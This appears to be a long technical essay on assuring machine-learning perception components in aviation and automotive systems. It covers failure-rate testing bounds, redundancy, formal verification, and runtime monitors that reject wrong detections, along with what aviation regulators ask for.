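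P(failure) = Σ w(x) × P(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the network's answer to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. Because P(x) varies between users, the same network can have different failure rates for different users. Suppose the runway detector fails on 1 per cent of approaches at dusk and 0.01 per cent at noon. An operator that flies a tenth of its approaches at dusk and the rest at noon will see failures on about 0.11 per cent of all its approaches, and one that flies half at dusk and half at noon will see about 0.5 per cent.

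### Testing without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, engineers can ask how large p could be before such a clean result would be surprising. For 95 per cent confidence, they find the p at which a clean result has only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

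p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, 3,000 approaches without a failure support a failure probability of at most about one in a thousand. The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test, in that a component with a failure probability exactly at the limit would pass one time in 20.

The same calculation works for hours of operation.

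| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | 1,000 units running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so meeting the target in the last row would then take 4.7 billion hours of testing. Testing can support the targets at the top of the table but not the one at the bottom. A shorter test without failures hardly distinguishes good components from much worse ones. A component that fails once in 100,000 hours will pass a 1,000-hour test 99 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in a billion hours will pass only slightly more often.

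### What the count assumes

The calculation requires independent trials, and consecutive video frames are nearly identical. Dario and colleagues, for example, used a validation set of 1,458 public images from only five runways. If a detector made no mistakes on these images, 3/n would put the upper limit on its failure probability at 0.2 per cent. But if its mistakes depend mainly on the runway, there are only five trials, and the exact formula raises the limit to 45 per cent for a new runway. The right figure is somewhere between these, depending on how much the images of one runway differ.

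Test conditions also have to occur as often as they will in operation, and engineers already struggle to show that their data are representative in this way. The National Academies add that learning methods tend to make more mistakes on rare cases in order to make fewer on common ones. If a rare case becomes common, the failure rate rises even though the network is the same.

Finally, the component must stay the same, so strictly speaking, retraining resets the count of hours to zero. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a week collect 10,000 hours between weekly updates. Even with no failures, this is only enough to support a failure rate of at most three in 10,000 hours for the version in use. Yet the National Academies consider regular retraining necessary in open environments, because new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing. Retraining to fix known failures therefore also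 removes much of the evidence that other failures are rare.

A team can recover some of this evidence by running old recordings through the new network. This works for a detector whose output doesn't affect what the camera sees next. If the car steers by that output, the recording no longer applies, because a different output would have led to different images. The team also risks gradually turning its test data into training data if it keeps fixing the failures it finds in the same recordings and then testing on them again.

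### The target applies to the system

Engineers can reply that a neural network does not have to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. The National Academies agree that the task is to design a system that meets the target even though its learned components cannot. The Academies suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, for when camera-based recognition fails. A component could also report its own uncertainty, so that the system relies on it only when the uncertainty is low.

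Aircraft makers don't test an airliner for three billion hours either. Pai explains that they divide the failure target for the whole aircraft among its hardware components. For software, they rely on the development process, as car makers do under ISO 26262, and make that process stricter where a failure would be more serious. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both a rigorous process and a failure target for AI components. Relying on the process alone would be hard, because much of its rigour consists of checking software against a specification, and AI components don't have one.

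How much redundancy helps depends on how many failures the channels have in common, for instance in heavy rain. Suppose a system has two channels, a camera and a radar, that each fail once in 1,000 demands. Independent failures would coincide once in a million demands. If q is the failure probability of each channel and β is the share of its failures that both channels have in common, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

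With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The system therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Making each channel ten times more reliable would make the system only about ten times more reliable if β stayed the same. Even if the channels shared just one failure in a thousand, they would fail together about twice in a million demands.

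Assuming that the two channels fail independently also greatly reduces the testing needed. A team needs about 3,000 demands without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each channel, but three million to support one in a million by testing the pair together. The smaller test cannot establish independence, because if the channels fail together once in 10,000 demands, there is still a 74 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in 3,000. The team therefore has to argue for independence on other grounds, for example that a low sun blinds a camera but not a radar. A runtime monitor needs the same kind of justification, because it acts as a second channel when it rejects the network's wrong answers.

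Bensalem and colleagues consider it sufficient to set a requirement on the average error rate over all inputs if failures of the perception component are unrelated to other failures in the system. If the failures may be related, they recommend a guarantee for the particular input the system is processing, which is harder to obtain.

### From an aircraft's target to a single image

After dividing up the system's target, a team must convert the component's share into a requirement for the network. Pai does this for an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they approach one. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a missing warning counts as a "minor" failure, which aviation guidance allows up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

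A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a hazard, limits the learned component to four failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to two in 10,000, partly because an average flight passes two signs. Pai calls the result a limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes more sense if the limit is per sign.

The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If every image has the same independent probability p of a miss, then

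P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, below the limit of two in 10,000. It reaches the limit at p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could meet this system's target, even though its 90 per cent detection rate is lower than the 97 per cent on ImageNet.

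The team then has to measure the miss rate accurately enough. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The team needs 26,393 independent samples for a tolerance ε of 0.012, which is half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and a probability δ of 0.001 of exceeding that tolerance. Pai notes that this number is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data.

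The weak point is again the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, while the network misses 9.9 per cent of images of the other signs. The average miss rate is just under 10 per cent, so the network meets the requirement for single images. But the system gives no warning for about one sign in 950, which is five times the limit. Pai accepts that the frames are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements. A team must then verify the component on realistic image sequences. To support the limit of two failures in 10,000 directly, the team would need to test about 15,000 signs without a missing warning.

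That much taxiing may be feasible because the failure is minor and the target is modest. Pai's method does not yet cover false alarms or confusion between signs, and Pai says this omission makes the current requirements too optimistic.

### Averages and rare large errors

An average can also hide rare but serious mistakes. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a ten-step validation procedure developed by Airbus and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. The procedure starts with collecting data and checking how they are split between training and testing, continues with several analyses of the errors, and ends with improving the model and giving each prediction an uncertainty range.

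Their main example is a network that predicts how close parts of a fuselage are to six kinds of structural failure, using 26 inputs such as loads and location. Engineers would use it during design in place of slower simulations. It would not run on an aircraft in flight, but the error analysis is still relevant to components that do.

The network did very well on roughly a million test points. For one kind of failure, about 90 per cent of its errors were between −0.045 and +0.048 on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the remaining errors were far larger than a bell curve would predict, and some of these made the structure look safer than it was. The errors also varied much more at a few of the fuselage's lengthwise stiffeners than at the others. Someone who knew only the average error and assumed a bell curve would have underestimated the most dangerous mistakes.

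Lacasa and colleagues calculate ranges that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, and new data confirmed that they do. One in 20 values still falls outside, and the range does not limit how far. They also suggest combining several ranges by keeping only their overlap, which they call the most conservative option. But the overlap is narrower than any of the original ranges, so it will contain the true value less often. A cautious engineer would use a range wide enough to include all the original ranges.

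The National Academies recommend measuring error rates separately for each scenario and requiring lower rates where a mistake would do more harm. This would expose a detector that fails on a tenth of landings into a low sun but has a good average because such landings are rare. It also requires much more testing, since showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each of fifty scenarios takes a total of about 150,000 trials without a failure.

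### What a formal proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, if engineers can describe both the inputs and the required output. For an image classifier, a typical property is

if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then network(x) = "pedestrian"

Here a is a photograph of a pedestrian and x is an altered version of it. The property covers every x in which no pixel's value differs from its value in a by more than ε.

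One way to prove that a network will answer "pedestrian" for every input in a given range is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, u − v), where u is between 0.5 and 0.6 and v is between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must be between 0.3 and 0.5. A verification tool repeats this for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for each of the network's final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for every other answer, the proof is complete.

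The ranges are often too wide, because this method treats quantities as unrelated when they depend on the same pixels. For instance, u − u is always zero, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1 when u is between 0 and 1. The tool can divide the set of inputs into smaller parts and try again, but the number of parts may grow exponentially. Other tools translate the network into a set of constraints and search for an input that violates the property. They can give a definite yes or no, but only for smaller networks.

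Proof works best when a network has few inputs, each with a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu networks, which give collision-avoidance advice to uncrewed aircraft, have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. One standard property is that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows how to check a set of such properties with commercial software. For these networks, the inputs a proof covers can correspond to a real part of the ODD, such as all encounters within certain distances and angles.

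The properties come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, in which research teams run their tools on the same problems and comparable hardware. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). At the seventh competition, held in Lisbon in 2026, the organisers again compared the tools' speed and ability to handle larger networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

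Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods based on approximate ranges could handle networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks in real systems had millions. After looking at that year's competition, the National Academies described verification as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. The tools already had difficulty with small networks for TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, and the runway detector's images have 64 times as many pixels. Larger networks such as VGGNet-16, which has about 138 million weights, also posed a memory problem if many pixels could change at once.

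Even with faster tools, nobody could state the full property to be proved, because there is no specification of a pedestrian. The proof above covers only small changes to one labelled photograph. If the pedestrian steps to the left, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat may change from black to white, and the new image is outside the proof. Weather causes similarly large changes. One proposal is to train a second network to imitate such changes and verify the first network against them, but the proof would then depend on how realistic the imitation was.

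Proving that an answer stays the same also does not prove that it is right. A network that answers "pedestrian" to every image would pass the test for every photograph of a pedestrian. In other cases the property is false, so no tool can prove it. The National Academies found, for example, that the best networks had not got much beyond 70 per cent accuracy on a well-known benchmark of deliberately altered images.

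Even a correct network can be part of an unsafe system. The competition checks the network's answer to a given input, whereas a related competition checks what happens when a vehicle or machine acts on those answers (Sasaki, 2026). For an aircraft, the first kind of proof might show that the network advises a left turn, and the second that following this advice keeps the aircraft clear of another aircraft. The second kind also requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves. In 2026, four tools were tested on 12 such problems.

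### A guarantee with a small error rate

Bensalem and colleagues think it unlikely that a learned component for a real application will ever be free of failures. They propose a guarantee that allows a small error rate:

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

The testing bound has much the same form. For 3,000 clean trials, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05.

In this method, engineers first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, and then examine the AI component in detail. For the component, they collect examples of the network's past decisions and group similar ones. They draw a box around each group in the space of the network's internal features and mark the box good or bad depending on whether the decisions were correct. In operation, a monitor accepts the network's answer if the new input falls into a good box and rejects it if it falls into a bad one.

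The guarantee requires estimates of the error rate within each box and of the share of future inputs that will fall into boxes the monitor can classify with confidence. If 99 per cent of inputs fall into such boxes, and at most one answer in 1,000 there is wrong, the system would accept a wrong answer for at most about one input in 1,000 and would need a fallback for the remaining 1 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues left the mathematics for combining the two estimates to future work.

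Dividing the inputs into boxes shows where errors occur, but it needs much more data. With 100 boxes and a 5 per cent chance that each limit is wrong, a few limits may well be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them together, a team can reduce that chance to 0.05 per cent per box. It then needs about 7,600 clean examples per box, or 760,000 in total, compared with 3,000 for a single average. This simple calculation also requires fresh examples, because those the team used to draw a box cannot count as an independent test of it.

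Some errors would remain however much data the team collected. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error rate into three parts, which come from imperfect training, the limits of the chosen type of network, and ambiguity in the data. More examples and a better network can reduce the first two, but they do not help if experienced pilots disagree about whether an image shows a runway.

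## Experiments on monitors that watch an AI component in operation

Testing before release does not find every failure, so engineers often add a runtime monitor to reject wrong outputs and let correct ones through. In experiments so far, monitors have usually caught more errors only by also rejecting many correct outputs.

### Three things to check

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether measured conditions, such as distance and approach angle, are within the domain's limits. An input monitor compares the image with the training data, without using the network's answer. An output monitor examines how the network processed the image. It may check the network's confidence, whether its internal values resemble those behind earlier correct answers, or whether the reported runway stays in the same place from one frame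 to the next.

These checks can disagree, as four imagined approaches with the runway detector show.

| Situation | ODD monitor | Input monitor | Output monitor | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon, but the approach is too steep | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Probably right |
| Low sun over snow-covered fields | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | May be right |
| Ordinary light, with a straight road beside the airfield; the reported position jumps between road and runway | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Wrong in some frames |
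| The same road, which the network steadily reports as the runway | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Wrong |

The error in the last row is the most dangerous. To detect it, the system would have to compare the network's output with another source, such as the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and the stored location of the runway.

### Monitoring the runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on the same detector, a small, fast network called YOLOv5-n. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen in training. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. To count as correct, the reported box's overlap with the true box had to be at least 70 per cent of the area the two boxes covered together, whereas many tests require only 50 per cent. By this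 standard, the network failed on 20.2 per cent of the images. The true figure may be slightly higher, since each image contained exactly one runway and the published recall of 78.1 per cent implies that the network missed at least 21.9 per cent of them.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against six ranges. The input monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy, which measures how varied the grey levels are. It rejected the image if any of these values was extreme compared with the training images, for instance in the outer 1 per cent. For the output monitor, the researchers drew boxes around groups of similar values from the network's last layer, much as Bensalem and colleagues propose. However, they used only values from correct detections in training. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside every box.

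The experiments measured three quantities, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted its answer, and availability cost is the share on which the network was correct but the monitor rejected its answer. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

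| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were right | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and output | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

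Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught nearly half of the errors. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The error rate among accepted images was therefore only slightly lower than without the monitors. The input monitor, when added to the other two, rejected another 13 per cent of images without lowering that rate. Only the output monitor's rejections were right much more often than chance.

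The ODD monitor gave a weak result because the network did almost as well outside the position and attitude limits as inside them. It failed on 22 per cent of the images outside the limits, which made up about a fifth of the test set, and on 20 per cent of the rest. The measure of lost availability is also somewhat unfair to this monitor, because it counts a correct answer outside the ODD as a loss, although the designers never promised that the detector would work there.

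In a second experiment, the researchers altered the same images with five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. For comparison with the table below, a monitor that rejected images at random would catch a percentage of errors equal to the percentage of images it rejected.

| Disturbance | Network's error rate | Input monitor: images rejected / errors caught | Output monitor: images rejected / errors caught |
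|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 40% / 37% | 13% / 21% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% / 100% | 30% / 34% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

In strong brightness and heavy noise, the input monitor let no errors through because it rejected every image. This is reasonable when the network is wrong four times out of five. In heavy fog, however, the network was still right on 71 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of them. Under any given condition, the monitor barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In effect, it switched the detector off when images in general looked strange. Under medium frosted blur, it rejected about as many images as it did without any disturbance.

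The output monitor did worse than random rejection under heavy noise. One likely reason is that it examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the network reports no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend removing clearly abnormal images with an input monitor before using an output monitor on the rest. They also conclude that these monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

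The researchers used one network and one set of synthetic images, and they judged each image separately, so another threshold or a better monitor could change the numbers considerably. Their input monitor was deliberately simple. If it rejected images in the lowest or highest 1 per cent for any of four properties, it should have rejected at most about 8 per cent of images like those in the training set, but it rejected 19 per cent of the undisturbed test images. Some of these showed positions that the team had excluded from training, and all showed runways that were not in the training set.

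### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Detecting unusual images is a different task from detecting wrong answers, though researchers long treated the two together. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a network's highest confidence score for both. Much of the later work concentrated on detecting unusual images, which is easier to test. Researchers can train a network on one collection of photographs, then mix in pictures from another and measure how well a detector separates them, without knowing whether the network's answers were right.

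Dario and colleagues credit Guérin and colleagues with the clearest case against this shortcut. Their 2023 paper showed that an unusual input is at best a rough sign of an error, and argued that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers. The runway experiment supports this argument, because its input monitor reacted strongly to fog that the network usually handled correctly.

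*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that the correct answers are often unavailable once a system is in operation. Engineers therefore measure changes in the data as a substitute for accuracy. During development, however, a team has labelled images and can measure directly how many wrong answers its monitor would have rejected.

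*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), from the University of York, is the most detailed survey from a safety perspective. It covers detection methods for each stage of a product's life, from data collection to operation. It uses a traffic-sign reader for European cars to illustrate different causes of problems. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the data cover well, because of how its developers trained it. An input monitor has a reasonable chance of detecting the Chinese sign but is unlikely to react to a well-covered sign that the network failed to learn.

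Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate "unusual" with "unsafe". In their example, a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, every picture is unusual, but the ceiling's colour has nothing to do with avoiding obstacles. A useful monitor would ignore the colour and react to an unfamiliar object on the floor. To build one, engineers have to know which features matter for the task, which is partly what they hoped the network would learn.

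Experiments suggest that choosing a monitoring method is difficult. Averly and Chao compared several scores and found that none was best for every dataset and network, although the simple confidence score did best overall. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 methods on networks trained with some wrong labels. Performance fell, and many methods could not distinguish ordinary images that the network had misclassified from unusual ones. Wrong labels are common in practice, so a monitor tested only with clean data may perform worse than expected.

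### Uncertainty that depends on the conditions

An output monitor often uses an estimate of the network's uncertainty, but the same estimate can imply a different chance of error in different weather. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1 per cent of images in clear daylight and 10 per cent in fog at dusk. In either condition, the monitor reports high uncertainty for 80 per cent of the detector's errors and 10 per cent of its correct answers. When it reports high uncertainty, the chance of error is 7 per cent in daylight and 47 per cent in fog. It would make sense to brake in fog but perhaps only to slow down in daylight.

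In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply this idea to automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space. They start with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and trace the events that could lead to it. They then list the conditions that make each event more likely, including rain, fog, lighting, a wet surface and speed. They turn this analysis into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each one.

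The network also takes the detector's uncertainty as an input. To estimate it, the method runs the detector several times on the same image, with random neurons switched off each time. If the answers vary widely, the detector is uncertain. While the car is moving, software enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network and calculates how much confidence to place in the detector under those conditions.

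Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this kind of monitor in a driving simulator with changing weather, but report no detection or false-alarm rates. Experts supply the initial probabilities, so the confidence score depends on the accuracy of their estimates until real data replace them. The ODD limits can also come from simulation records, but somebody should check them, because two rules in the published example conflict. One rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another, under the same light and visibility, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. A car at 60 km/h in dry weather meets the conditions of both rules. Hodge and colleagues say that estimates made by randomly switching off neurons are not good enough for most safety-critical uses in operation, though they can help with testing before release.

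### Why most alarms can be false

Even an apparently accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is outside the ODD. A monitor catches 95 per cent of those frames and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 frames, 100 are outside the ODD and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 frames inside. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are correct. In general,

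share of correct alarms = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of frames outside the ODD, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of other frames that it wrongly flags. At ten frames a second, this monitor would give a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Even if the monitor caught every frame outside the ODD, the share of correct alarms would still be only about 2 per cent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one ordinary frame in 1,000 by mistake, about fifty times fewer than now. A laboratory test can easily hide this problem, because if half the test images are outside the ODD, 95 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are correct. In the runway experiment, about a quarter of rejections were correct, but only because the network failed on a fifth of the images. If the network failed less often, the same detection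 and false-alarm rates would produce a smaller share of correct rejections.

Engineers usually try to filter out false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. Suppose the system reacts only if the monitor flags three consecutive frames, and errors in different frames are independent. The chance of three false flags is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, while the chance of three correct flags is 0.95³, or 86 per cent. For every 100,000 groups of three frames, 100 of them outside the ODD, the system raises 86 correct alarms and about 12 false ones. The share of correct alarms rises from 2 to 87 per cent, and at ten frames a second the filter delays an alarm by only a fraction of a second.

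In practice, whatever causes a monitor error in one frame will often cause another in the next. Suppose that in one of every 100 groups of three frames, something harmless but lasting, such as a dark forest below the aircraft, causes the monitor to flag all three. The filter removes nearly all the isolated errors, but about 1,000 false alarms remain alongside the 86 correct ones, so only 8 per cent of the alarms are correct. If every false alarm had a lasting cause, the filter would not remove any of them.

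Counting frames can even understate the problem of false alarms. One frame in 1,000 might mean a single fog bank that lasts 36 seconds in ten hours of flying. If the monitor wrongly raises an alarm for 5 per cent of those ten hours, ten seconds at a time, the crew gets 180 false alarms and one real one.

Filtering has a similar effect on missed detections. If the monitor overlooks single frames at random, it will almost certainly notice a fog bank that lasts for hundreds of frames. A longer wait does not help if the monitor is blind to a condition, as the input monitor nearly was to medium frosted blur. To reduce lasting errors, engineers have to find their causes or add different information, such as an airport's visibility report or a second type of sensor. Combining several image properties can help as well. In flight tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Torens, Jünger and colleagues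 (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the properties of the new image, μ contains their averages in the training data, and S describes how the properties vary together. If bright training images usually had many edges, for example, a fairly bright image with few edges gets a large distance, even though neither value is extreme alone. The team still has to choose the distance at which to reject an image. Torens and colleagues point out that a stricter limit should improve the detector's performance on the remaining images but leaves the aircraft without a detector more often.

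### After the alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if it triggers a useful response. The system may fall back on a simpler function, hand control to a person, or move to a safe state, where it can remain without serious danger. In the aviation standard practice ASTM F3269, a monitor watches a complex function and switches to a recovery function if the output could lead to an unsafe state. Torens and colleagues extend this monitoring to inputs, so that the system can switch before a wrong output appears.

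Their example is an air taxi that uses a camera to look for people on its landing site. The detector's ODD covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The aircraft may fly up to 100 metres high and at 15 metres per second, so it can leave the detector's ODD during normal flight. In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone over mannequins 12 times, deliberately flying too high, too low or too fast on some flights. For one flight, they put adhesive tape over the lens to blur the picture. They recorded 6,993 images in total. They conclude that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety.

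A safety switch accepted the detections only if neither the ODD monitor nor the input monitor raised an alarm. The software then sent the video with the monitors' results to an operator on the ground. A fully automatic version would also have to treat the landing site as unknown whenever a monitor rejects an image, because a missing detection could otherwise look like an empty site. The aircraft could hover and try again, or fly to another site if the alarm continued.

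The runway detector's aircraft cannot hover, so the response to an alarm depends on its distance from the runway. At about 33 metres per second, a light aircraft takes nearly three minutes to reach the runway from the far end of the detector's range and less than five seconds from the near end. Far away, the system can blank the display and the pilot has time to look outside. Close to the ground, the pilot must land by eye or go around (climb away and try again), and a false alarm is distracting and may cause an unnecessary manoeuvre. The fallback must also work in the conditions that caused the alarm. If fog blocks the camera's view, it may also block the pilot's, so going around is probably the only good choice.

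Stopping is usually safe for a train, except in cases such as a fire on board in a tunnel. The main problem is the time it takes. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres and just over a minute to stop. If its camera recognises obstacles at 500 metres, an alarm about a poor image cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle that is already close, but it can make the train slow down until it can stop within the distance the camera can see. Frequent false alarms would delay the train and others behind it, so a railway may prefer to slow the train for a weak alarm and stop it only for a strong one.

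Handing control to a person has limits in both cases. A pilot using the landing aid is already flying, but a supervisor who has not been driving needs time to understand the situation. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust a monitor. An operator who has dismissed 50 false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022) describes monitors that learn to predict from a series of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. An earlier warning leaves more options for responding, so a train, for example, could slow down before it reaches thick fog. However, mistaken predictions would be another source of false alarms.

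### Evidence for the monitor

A monitor can fail too, so engineers also need evidence that it works. Even for an ODD monitor with fixed limits, they have to show that the sensors are accurate and the limits are right. A monitor that learned its limits from data needs more evidence, and Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for it, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate.

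Measuring a monitor's detection rate takes many failures, which are rare in a good network. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor catches at least 95 per cent of wrong answers, a team must see it catch 59 independent wrong answers without a miss. If the network fails on one approach in 1,000, collecting that many takes about 59,000 approaches. Engineers can produce failures faster in simulation, if the simulation is realistic enough. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta of DLR propose generating scenarios inside and at the edges of an ODD, with simulated rain, snow and fog, and running the monitor on them.

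Even a monitor that catches 95 per cent of wrong answers would let through far too many for current image recognition to meet the strictest aviation targets, because it reduces their number only by a factor of 20.

Adding a monitor can also introduce new faults. In the DLR flight tests, the monitoring software needed an unstable test version of the flight controller's software, which might have failed in the air. The team therefore installed two controllers, one to fly the drone and one to supply data to the monitors. The team did not run the detector and the monitors on independent hardware, although it considers this important for certification.

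### What laboratory tests leave out

Many experiments test monitors on collections of separate images, where unusual examples are far more common than they would be for a vehicle in operation. These experiments can compare monitors under equal conditions, but they cannot show how often a crew would hear a false alarm or how long it would last. To find out, a team needs long, unselected recordings of normal operation as well as examples of failure.

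The ranking of monitors also depends on which unusual images are used to test them. Strong noise or a photograph of an entirely different subject is easy to detect. Hodge and colleagues report that monitors do worse on inputs that look much like the training data but differ in meaning, such as a traffic sign with one unfamiliar symbol. Standard image collections and methods exist for comparing monitors, but many other fields lack equivalents.

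According to Hodge and colleagues, very few publications report how long a monitor takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it could take. A monitor that averages 20 milliseconds but occasionally needs half a second is not fast enough for an emergency brake. Most tests also use small or medium-sized datasets, while a vehicle has to process several streams of sensor data at once.

Few experiments include the fallback. The runway study counted rejected images but did not simulate what the pilot would do next, so its safety gain measures avoided outputs rather than avoided accidents. The three published metrics treat every rejected image alike, though the consequences for the pilot can differ. If the monitor rejects one bad frame and the tracking software correctly estimates the runway's position from earlier frames, the pilot may notice nothing, but if the monitor rejects a long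 series of frames when the aircraft is just above the ground, the pilot has to react within seconds.

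## What standards and regulators ask for, and what can be certified

An engineer with an operational design domain (ODD), test results and a working monitor still needs to know what evidence an authority will accept. In October 2026, most documents written for AI components were guidance, drafts or voluntary standards, and some of the most detailed were for aviation.

### Learning assurance in aviation

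DO-178, the aviation software standard, requires testers of all but the least critical programs to show that their tests have run every statement in the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why such measures fail for neural networks. Every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can give 100 per cent coverage. Individual weights are also hard to trace back to a requirement.

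EASA asks for learning assurance. Under its definition, an applicant has to show that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected". The component must also meet its requirements, perform adequately on data it has not seen, and be robust. EASA adds a second V, for data and training, to the conventional V-shaped development process, which makes a W.

For the runway detector, the team would first derive the component's requirements, such as the largest acceptable share of missed runways, from those of the whole system, and define the component's ODD. It would then specify, collect and label the images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. After choosing a type of network and a training method, it would train the network and check the result on data it had kept back. At this point, the middle of the W, the team would have a trained model on an office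 computer.

The right half of the W begins when the team moves the model to the aircraft. Aircraft computers have limited power, so the team may have to simplify the network, for instance by rounding its weights, and then show that the simplified network is no worse. The team tests the converted model on the aircraft's hardware, arranges an independent check of the data and training, and compares the component's performance with the original requirements. The ordinary system tests follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that if the team later changes the computer, it has to work out which of these steps to repeat.

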